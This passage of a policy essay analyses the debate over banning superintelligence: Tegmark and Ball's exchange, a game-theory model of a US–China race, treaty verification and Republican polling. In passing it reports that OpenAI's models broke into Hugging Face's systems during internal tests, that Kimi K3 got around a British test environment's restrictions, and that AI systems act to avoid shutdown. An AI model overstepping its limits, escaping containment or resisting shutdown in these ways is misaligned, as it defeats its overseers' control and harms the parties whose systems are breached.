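This is a sensible rule for dangers that give some warning. Tegmark's objection was that superintelligence might not. People learned to make cars safe by watching accidents, he said, but nobody proposes to learn about hydrogen bombs by selling them in supermarkets. He also thought it unfair to demand a detailed mechanism. The makers of thalidomide could not have explained in advance how a sedative would injure unborn children, and a trial could have revealed the danger anyway. (He repeated his false figure for American victims.)

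Both men estimated the probability of catastrophe, but neither estimate is well supported. Ball said 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't consider the concept serious, according to Cognitive Revolution. Tegmark put the probability that people would lose control without regulation above 90%, citing his group's finding that control fails 92% of the time "in our most optimistic scenario". The published paper's results are less pessimistic, especially for debates, and they cover only one method of control.

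Shapira concluded that people disagreed over policy because they estimated these probabilities differently, and that two people who both put the risk at 25% or 40% would propose similar laws. This is only partly right, because someone who thought disaster quite likely could still share Ball's fear that vested interests would take control of a regulator or that a single licensed laboratory would become too powerful.

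Ball also had a "sneaking suspicion" that if a leading company's model seemed likely to overthrow the government, the company would call the government instead of releasing it. Tegmark replied that the company might not know the model was dangerous. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that withholding a release may also come too late, because its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

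### The machine that solves mathematics

Ball's example of a harmless GPT-7 is unusually easy to check because part of it has already come true. During 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Others remain open, so AI has not "largely solved mathematics" as Ball imagined, but with more than three years left before his date, it has come much closer than most people expected.

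This supports Ball's argument about definitions. A system can outdo every living mathematician without being able to take over a country, and a law that treated the first ability as proof of the second would have prevented those results. The point is weaker against the statement than against a carelessly written law, because the preamble's strict definition would not cover a system that excels only at mathematics.

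The speed of the results strengthens Tegmark's case. Ball expected safety standards for general AI models to develop gradually over a decade or more, and when Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence, Ball answered, "Maybe." Learning from experience takes time, so Ball's plan gets worse if the capabilities arrive years early and the standards do not.

The 2026 results do not show whether such a machine is free of grave danger. Proving theorems harmed nobody, but Ball also listed faster AI research among the benefits of his GPT-7, and this was what worried Tegmark. Ball argued that every important technology improves itself, since people use iron tools to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and none of these loops has run out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been in the loop to set the pace. Without people setting the pace, a chain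 reaction can go as fast as a nuclear explosion.

By the following summer, many people inside the companies shared Tegmark's concern. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). In the full text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to help develop the means to slow that work internationally, in case that becomes necessary.

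Ball, who had joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures, signed the petition. He wrote that he did not know whether the world would ever need to slow AI down, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The petition doesn't include a ban, and Ball had not accepted one. In 2025 he had doubted that countries would cooperate and feared what they would create if they did, but he was now asking them to prepare. The petition is a fair example of the third option that thezvi had accused him of ignoring.

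### Sacks, Kratsios and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Kratsios objected to the government's involvement in the question. FedScoop reports that he told a technology trade group that the Biden administration had "hijacked" the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that sets technical standards, and turned it into an agency for testing the safety of models. He thought the institute had strayed from its purpose by running evaluations for existential risk. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's advice to Tegmark, since Ball said such an evaluation might persuade him.

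In August 2025, more than two months before the statement, Sacks argued on technical grounds against the "Doomer narratives", which he said had assumed that one model would suddenly improve itself and leave its rivals behind. He said the best models were instead close in ability, and companies kept overtaking one another (Fortune (2025)). Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes him as saying that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and needed people to prompt them and check their work. He was pleased that competition "avoids centralized control", another aim he shares with Bannon.

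His first point addresses the scenario of a single runaway machine, but the scientists' argument doesn't depend on that scenario, because several companies could each build a system that nobody can correct. Events in 2026 weakened his second point. People set the overall task for OpenAI's models, but the models themselves chose Hugging Face as a target.

In November, less than three weeks after the statement, Sacks turned from the argument to the people making it, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She attributes more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do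 the most good. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

Sacks does not seem to have mentioned the statement, but the theory covers FLI because the donors Weiss-Blatt lists include its backers Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Rich donors don't make a warning false, as the student blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg. He also noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The poll shows only that Americans and Chinese people feel differently about AI, and the two groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to effective altruists.

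The theory explains Bannon especially badly, because he despises technology billionaires, including several who warn about AI. Sacks eventually extended the idea to conservatives. In a post attacking Humans First, an AI safety group, he shared an article alleging that effective altruists had "infiltrated the conservative right". Treating conservative critics as dupes let Sacks avoid arguing with them, which was probably convenient for an official whose president depended on their listeners.

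When The New York Times profiled Sacks at the end of November 2025, Bannon directly criticised Sacks's conflicts of interest and warned of a "road to perdition" (quoted in emptywheel (2025), *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!*). Sacks's spokesperson told the paper that Sacks wanted American technology to win. In January 2026 Sacks was still blaming "pessimism" rather than an opponent, warning that it could make America lose the AI race (Bove (2026), *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

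By early June 2026 Fortune was calling Sacks the "former AI czar", though he still advised the White House from outside. Krishnan announced that month that he would leave at the end of June, without giving a reason (Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026)). Ball's new job soon brought him into conflict with his old allies. After he predicted that the administration would end up discouraging companies from using Chinese models, Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve an established company, in this case OpenAI. Ball, who had earlier warned Tegmark that companies would bend AI regulation to their own advantage, said his prediction was not a recommendation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" (Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*).

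## How did the signers deal with the argument that China would build it first?

Max Tegmark argued that nobody can win a race to build a machine its makers can't control, so the United States and China would each hold back out of self-interest, without having to trust each other. Steve Bannon doubts that Beijing would be so rational and wants to cut China off from American technology. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wants Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping. The two plans would hinder each other. Tegmark's argument works only if both governments doubt they could control superintelligence and each is fairly sure that the other has stopped.

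### The objection

In 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Daniel Castro replied in an ITIF statement that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because America did. He said a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

The argument that China would build superintelligence first is serious even for people who share the scientists' fears. If superintelligence is likely to escape control, stopping doesn't make America safer, because a system that escapes in Shanghai threatens Americans as much as one that escapes in San Francisco. If it turns out to be controllable, a one-party state will own it, and America will be worse off for having stopped. A country with a comfortable lead can also take a few months for testing before a dangerous step, which a country that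 is behind probably won't do.

Dean Ball made a milder version of the point in his debate with Tegmark. In Shapira's transcript, he calls it "a really big cost" for America to slow down when others don't, though he based his case on other objections. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said more bluntly that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

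The argument that China would build superintelligence first is an objection to a ban by one country. The statement names no country, so the signers could answer that China should stop too, but they then had to explain why it would.

### Tegmark's two races

Tegmark told Ball that China is the main reason people in Washington give for leaving AI unregulated. He called this argument "baloney" because it confuses two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools that it can control. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. He calls this second race a "suicide race" because the winner would lose control of its country to the machine.

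On Glenn Beck's programme he compared this to the Cold War. America competed with the Soviet Union for dominance and won, but neither side launched a nuclear attack, because both knew it would be suicide and each knew that the other knew. He repeated the comparison at an event that Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, saying that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other and did not need to. The newsletter Pekingnology published the transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

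Tegmark also argued that China's leaders like control too much to allow a technology that might overthrow them. He cited Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in place of the Communist Party. Musk saw "a lot of long faces", and Tegmark said that China brought out its first AI regulations within a month. But regulation was already under way when Musk visited at the end of May. Chinese regulators had published draft rules for chatbots in April and had been regulating recommendation algorithms since 2022. The chatbot rules also mostly govern content. They support the widely accepted view that Beijing likes control, but they have little to do with superintelligence.

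Leaders could also want control without believing that superintelligence would take it away. If they thought their engineers could control it, they might want it even more. Tegmark said that Beijing watches its AI companies much more closely than Washington watches American ones. That oversight would help Beijing stop the companies, but it might also make Beijing confident that it could manage whatever they built.

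The Cold War is also an awkward precedent, because the statement asks countries not to build superintelligence at all. The United States and the Soviet Union never used their nuclear weapons against each other, but by the mid-1980s they had built more than 60,000 warheads between them. Both governments could also see that a nuclear attack would be suicidal because the enemy would retaliate. Superintelligence would destroy its builders through a technical failure, and experts still disagree about how likely that failure is.

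### Can rivals hold back without trust?

A simple calculation with illustrative values shows when Tegmark is right. The values are based only on the assumption that domination by a rival is bad and that losing control of superintelligence is much worse.

Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence keeps control of it. If neither country builds it, each gets 0. If only one builds it and keeps control, that country gets 10 and its rival gets −20. If that country loses control, both get −100.

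If the rival is holding back, building is worth 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100, where *p* is the probability of keeping control. This is above zero only if *p* exceeds about 0.91, so a government that expected to keep control nine times out of ten would still do better not to build. As Tegmark said, it needs no goodwill towards its rival to reach that conclusion.

If the rival will build whatever happens, staying out is worth 80*p* − 100. Joining the race gives even odds of winning, so the average result is −5 if the winner keeps control and −100 if it doesn't. Haste might make control harder, so let *q* be the chance of keeping control in a race. Joining is then worth 95*q* − 100, which beats staying out whenever *q* is more than about 0.84 of *p*. Unless racing cuts the chance of control by roughly a sixth or more, each country should race, even if it expects the race to end in disaster.

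The same government, with the same fears, might therefore hold back or race depending on what it expects its rival to do. The table covers the case where racing does not reduce the chance of control. Holding back is still the better choice as long as the probability that the rival builds superintelligence is no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Chance of keeping control | Build alone | Stay out while the rival builds | Join the race | Hold back if the rival's chance of building is below |
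|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −89 | −92 | −90.5 | 98% |
| 50% | −45 | −60 | −52.5 | 86% |
| 80% | −12 | −36 | −24 | 50% |
| 90% | −1 | −28 | −14.5 | 7% |
| 95% | +4.5 | −24 | −9.75 | Never |

Tegmark's estimate of over 90% for losing control puts him at or below the top row. Someone with that estimate should hold back unless the rival is almost certain to build, so trust hardly matters. But Tegmark also told Ball that Dario Amodei has put the risk at 15% to 25%. A government that accepted Amodei's figure would be close to the 80% row, where suspecting a 50% chance of cheating is enough to restart the race. In the 90% row, where the risk of losing control is lower, suspecting a 7% chance is enough.

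Tegmark is right that the two countries needn't like or believe each other, but both need to share his pessimism about controlling superintelligence, and each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. If Beijing thought it had a 95% chance of control, it would build superintelligence regardless of what Washington did, and Washington would have to plan for that. Safety research could therefore make matters worse for a while. Raising the chance of control from 50% to 90% would make the technology much safer, but it would also make each side quicker to abandon restraint while a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe remained.

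### Quarantine or treaty?

Bannon and Sanders would supply that confidence in opposite ways. Both spoke in Washington on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, organised by FLI. As Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, speaking after him, said that America should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party at once, before turning to regulation at home. He wanted to stop China from getting American chips, legally or on the black market, and from stealing American technology. He has also long wanted to keep Chinese companies out of American capital markets and Chinese students out of American universities.

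Bannon's plan has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what China's leaders think of the risk. If they can't get enough chips, they can't build superintelligence soon, and America can stop with less danger of falling behind. But an embargo only delays China and does not end the race. It gives Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own chips, and if America did stop, its lead would shrink each year. Putting the quarantine first also suits opponents of a ban, who could say that regulation at home must wait until the quarantine is complete.

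Sanders needs Xi's agreement, and Xi has little reason to restrain his own AI industry at the request of a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips. Beijing would probably see the two policies together as a plan to preserve America's lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had already called Anthropic's appeals to slow down a "Cold War" tactic. A treaty would also be a problem for Bannon, because it would require the two countries to share information about their AI systems, and his quarantine is meant to prevent that kind of contact.

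The plans can coexist up to a point. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, and Reagan signed an arms treaty with Gorbachev while those controls were in force. Sanders and Casar include export controls in their own bill, alongside international agreements. But Sanders could offer to relax the controls in return for a treaty, whereas Bannon wants them because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party shouldn't have the technology at all.

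Sanders had already been criticized for seeking cooperation with China. Before his April event, which two Chinese academics joined by video, Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The Washington Post called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, replied to such doubts that the American government had never asked China to cooperate.

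### What China has said and done

Chinese officials take the risk of uncontrolled AI seriously, at least on paper. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a September 2024 safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw. The framework accepted that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A revision a year later warned that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the regulator told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and said users should still make the final decision. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". The 2024 framework is closer to the scientists' argument than anything Bannon said in interviews before the statement.

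Fear of losing control has not led Beijing to favour a slowdown. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman agreed with him. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). That weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on six dangers from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026)). Chen also named American models as a threat to China's infrastructure.

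For Beijing, as for Bannon, control is partly about which people have power. A minister who worried mainly about the regime would be satisfied with a superintelligence that obeyed the Communist Party. Chinese companies also release powerful models for anyone to download and modify, which would be surprising if the government refused to tolerate technology it can't control. In August, Kimi K3, a model from one of these companies, Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

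The best evidence of shared pessimism comes from Chinese academics. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said at Sanders's event that he and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University had backed the statement. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. Zeng said nobody has the evidence or the practical means to keep superintelligence safe, a point close to the statement's first condition. He doubts anyone can make AI provably safe, but hopes "super altruistic" AI might be possible someday. Xue rejected the idea of a race between the US and China and proposed that they develop safety standards together. Two prominent advisers would hardly have told a US senator this if their government strongly objected, so the government at least tolerates the view, though it may not share it.

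Trump and Xi did begin to discuss the subject. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House also said that they would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Later announcements that mention "super intelligence" may therefore refer to AI in general. Trump almost certainly meant it that way when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and he called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence" (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

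In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent, who had attacked Sanders in April for talking to Chinese experts, announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), and the dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Trump was therefore trying mild versions of Bannon's plan and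 Sanders's at the same time. He got some modest agreements, but none of them is known to limit what either country may build.

### Checking that the other side has stopped

An incident channel lets one government tell the other about an accident, but it can't show whether either is secretly training a superintelligence. The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill doesn't explain how America would find out.

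The most developed proposal is the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They assume that America and China don't trust each other, so they would limit the computing used to train a model and have inspectors track the chips. Chips are practical to track because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But if better training methods greatly reduced the computing required, a country could stay within the limit and still build the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research too, which is far harder to enforce because a better method can start as an idea in one person's head.

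Tegmark's own example also shows the need for verification. Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the treaty he signed with Gorbachev in 1987 to abolish intermediate-range missiles relied on inspection. American inspectors spent the next thirteen years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and their Soviet and later Russian counterparts did the same in Magna, Utah. A similar AI treaty would station Chinese inspectors at American data centres. Sanders could defend that in exchange for getting Americans into Chinese ones, but Bannon would have to give up his quarantine to accept it.

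## How did conservative audiences and voters respond?

Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast. But many were already uneasy when Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the statement, and polls show no rise in their concern over the following months. How the two men's own listeners reacted is much less clear. FLI's poll found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI for now, but Max Tegmark's claim that 95% don't want a race is much stronger than the data support. Republicans were once more worried about AI than Democrats and are now less worried, perhaps because their party holds the White House.

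### The listeners

It is unclear how many of Bannon's and Beck's listeners signed. FLI's count passed 15,000 on the day of both broadcasts, but news organisations around the world were also reporting on Prince Harry that day, and the total doesn't show what led each person to sign.

Comments on the programmes' own pages would be a poor guide to how audiences responded. Only a minority of unusually keen people comment, and Blaze Media addresses its invitation to comment to subscribers, so a thread under the Tegmark interview would mostly reflect the views of people who already pay to hear Beck.

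The best-known figure for calls to Congress is Mike Davis's count of 9,000 contacts from listeners of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, but it comes from the earlier fight over state AI laws. Davis helped run that campaign and had reason to make it sound large. If his count is roughly right, Bannon's audience will act on AI when Congress is about to vote on something they oppose, but the statement did not involve such a vote.

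Beck told listeners that he disagreed with some of the other signers on almost everything, so he seems to have expected some discomfort about them. It is also unclear whether anyone refused to sign alongside Susan Rice or Prince Harry. Polls of Republicans are the closest substitute for evidence about the two audiences, although many Republicans listen to neither programme.

### FLI's poll

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran FLI's poll from 29 September to 5 October 2025, before the statement came out. The firm surveyed 2,000 randomly selected adults online, reaching them by text message and through a panel, with a margin of error of 2.2 points (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

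Few people have a settled view on superintelligence, so the firm described it first. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that its planning could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations". They also read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The description was reasonably balanced, but the results show what people think just after reading it, which may differ from what they would say unprompted.

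The table shows where respondents stood. The shares for normal business and for the remainder come from subtraction.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Views the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
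| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | About 4% |

The first two rows make up the 64% that FLI advertised. All of those people would presumably support a prohibition today, so the figure is a fair measure of opposition to building superintelligence now, but a worse measure of support for the statement's conditions. In the press release, Hardin says the 64% believe superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable". But nearly half of them had said that nobody should ever build it, which is closer to Joe Allen's position than to Yoshua Bengio's. Bryson Gillette's summary of the second answer includes neither scientific agreement nor the public buy-in that the statement also requires.

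Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race is harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains that the other 5% want development "as quickly as possible". But not everyone in the 95% opposes a race. About 11% of respondents were content with normal business processes, which at present means several companies racing each other, and a fifth were ambiguous or fell into the remainder. Tegmark could safely have said that about two-thirds of Americans oppose the race and 5% want it to go as fast as possible.

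The press release also describes the 5% as supporters of "unregulated development", but answers to another question in the same survey contradict this. The firm asked people whether they supported various approaches to AI, including unrestricted development. Among those who did worst on a quiz about what AI can already do, 39% supported it. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up almost 6% of all adults, and the true total must be higher.

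Some of this support was probably not carefully thought through. Respondents could support several approaches, and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was the second most popular option among the same low scorers. Of all respondents, 23% called the possible extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant it, but others probably misunderstood a confusing question. The same caution applies to the 73% who supported slow, heavily regulated development, though only 12% opposed strong regulation.

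Republicans do not stand out much in the results. Bryson Gillette describes the 64% as ideologically similar to adults overall. Republicans made up 47% of the 16% who would let development continue. If they were about two-fifths of the sample, roughly one Republican in five took that view. Like Democrats, Republicans favoured heavy regulation over the other approaches.

Conservatives differed more from other adults in whom they trusted. When asked whose guidance on AI safety they trusted most, 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women said nobody's, compared with about a fifth of all adults. Under the statement, lifting the ban would depend partly on scientists' judgment, so even conservatives who support the ban might not believe scientists who say it can end.

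### Republicans in independent polls

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Roser used only polls that recruit people at random, because polls open to anyone are sometimes badly wrong. One open poll found that a fifth of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

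Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, so its surveys are the best guide to change over time. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* gives the figures by party for June 2025, and Roser gives them for a year later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a random-sample poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, run jointly by the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre.

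Other polls add detail but deserve less weight. YouGov (2026) and its later poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), both use a panel that people choose to join. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, also used web panels. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI is for society.

| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
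|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% |
| Pew, June 2026, from Roser | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 49% | 56% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 73% | 80% |
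| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, from Labow | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |

Republicans and Democrats are almost equally likely to think AI is at least somewhat risky, but that category includes both mild worry and terror. When YouGov asked who considered the risks very serious, the gap between the parties was 24 points. Republican concern is therefore common but often mild, and a campaigner could quote whichever figure suits the argument.

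None of the questions in the table is about a ban on superintelligence. Quinnipiac came closer in September 2026, when it offered Americans four options for what AI companies should do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The "slow down" option probably attracted some people who would have backed a halt in FLI's poll. But Quinnipiac asked about powerful AI in general, so someone who chose "slow down" could still want companies never to build superintelligence.

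Republicans also become less cautious when a question mentions China. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of every group, but Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose speed. Tegmark had tried to answer this argument for speed on Beck's programme, but it evidently still appeals to some of the people he was addressing.

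Many Republican voters apparently disagree with Donald Trump's priorities on AI without holding it against him. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety first and only 28% thought Trump did. Yet 40% approved of his AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure, while 77% approved of the job he was doing as president.

AI does seem to have hurt Republicans with other voters, though polls differ on how much. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. In AP-NORC's poll of adults that month, the parties were almost level, at 23% and 21%, and 39% trusted neither. The wording explains part of the difference, because Quinnipiac didn't offer "no difference between the parties" as an answer and respondents had to volunteer it.

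### What worries Republicans

Republicans care about both human control of AI and protecting jobs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and competing with China.

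The two worries often go together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was for jobs, including his own, because he could imagine self-driving lorries running on the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*. His first fear resembles Bannon's and his second resembles Beck's, so a poll that let him choose only one would not record both.

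Respondents could have taken "human control" to mean several things, from control of a superintelligence to a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis. Quinnipiac University asked a more specific question and found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Bannon's complaint about the few men who drive AI fits the first worry, and the scientists' fear of loss of control fits the second. These figures cover all adults, so Republicans might divide differently.

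Republicans are less concerned than Democrats about AI's effect on jobs. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 47% of Republicans were worried about AI's threat to jobs. That is still a lot of people, but Bannon's most practical argument, about jobs, appeals more to Democratic voters than to Republican ones.

Bannon's hostility to corporate power may be spreading among Republicans, but it is far from unique to them. According to Gallup (2026), 35% of Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41% a year earlier but still a higher share than among Democrats or independents. Fortune's list of priorities from the AP-NORC poll does not include children, a major issue in the fight over state laws, so they can't be ranked against the other priorities.

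In FLI's poll, between 61% and 66% of respondents accepted each of six risks of superhuman AI, from extinction to the concentration of power in whoever creates it, as a good reason not to build it. The poll doesn't settle which danger matters most, because the shares are so close and people who dislike an idea tend to accept every argument against it.

### Did the commentators lead or follow?

Republicans were worried about AI before most of them could have heard about it from Bannon or Beck. In 2021, when Bannon had only recently hired Allen, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, and the gap was similar in 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that 41% of 1,477 survey respondents who leaned heavily Republican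 agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid work on powerful AI for the time being. Some of them may have read about candidates using AI to deceive voters shortly before answering, which could have raised the figure.

The commentators do not seem to have led Republican opinion, since concern about AI did not rise among Republicans as they talked about it more. Pew found that it fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, a period that included many of their warnings. It was 50% in June 2025, four months before the statement, and 49% eight months after it. Among Democrats, concern rose from 51% to 56% over the same year.

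The most likely reason for the earlier fall is Trump's victory in the 2024 election. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion continuously, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024 and stayed ahead. It suggests that people may welcome a powerful new technology more when their own party runs the government. Attitudes to regulation fit that idea. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

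Bannon and Beck were therefore working against their own party's leader. Republican concern might have fallen further without them, and national polls could easily miss a large change among their listeners. If 5% of Republicans listened regularly and a fifth of them changed their minds, the national Republican figure would move by only one point, well within the margin of error.

In experiments on other issues, people's views of a policy depended on which politician they were told supported it. At the start of Trump's first term, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a policy and told others nothing about his view. Many of those told his position moved towards it, even when it was liberal, and those who knew least about politics moved most. Stephen Nicholson's experiments during the 2008 election are less encouraging for anyone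 collecting signatures, because people were not persuaded when their own party's candidate backed a policy but became less supportive when the other party's candidate did.

Both findings suggest that the statement's famous names would have a limited effect on Republicans. Trump has much more influence than a broadcaster, and he opposes a slowdown. Rice, who worked for Obama, might put off some of the people Bannon attracts. But neither experiment tested broadcasters, whose audiences listen to them for hours a week, or a list that deliberately mixed the two sides. A proper test would show similar groups of Republicans the statement with Bannon's and Beck's names, Rice's and Harry's, all four, or none. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

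Explaining the danger might change more minds than endorsing a petition. Beck had told his listeners in the spring that AI systems can already act to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half of the respondents to Bryson Gillette's quiz knew this. Among those who scored well on the quiz, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI for now, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. The high scorers were also older and better educated, so their knowledge may not be the cause of the difference. If it is, Beck's segment on the shutdown test could have changed more minds than the interview in which he asked people to sign.

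These polls can't show whether the statement achieved FLI's aim of creating common knowledge, since people could learn that others share their doubts without becoming more worried themselves. To find out whether Bannon and Beck helped, a pollster would have to ask Republicans, before and after telling them who signed, how many other Republicans they think are worried about superintelligence.

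## Did the shared signatures lead to shared political action?

The signers worked together best when they were trying to stop something or agreeing on principles. Steve Bannon and Joe Allen opposed overriding state AI laws, and Congress again refused to do so late in 2025, but Donald Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order. In March 2026 Bannon, Allen and Glenn Beck all endorsed a longer declaration that repeated the call to prohibit superintelligence. The signers split once proposals became specific. Bannon and other Trump allies asked for licensing, while two progressives wrote a bill for a permanent ban. Reports from the bill's launch name no Republican lawmaker who supported it and mention no endorsement from Bannon or Beck.

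### Pre-emption returns

The dispute over whether Washington would override state AI laws continued after the Senate's vote in July 2025. In November the White House floated an executive order that would challenge those laws in court and attach conditions to federal grants, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Supporters of pre-emption also hoped to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out in early December. Axios called this a significant loss for Trump and David Sacks.

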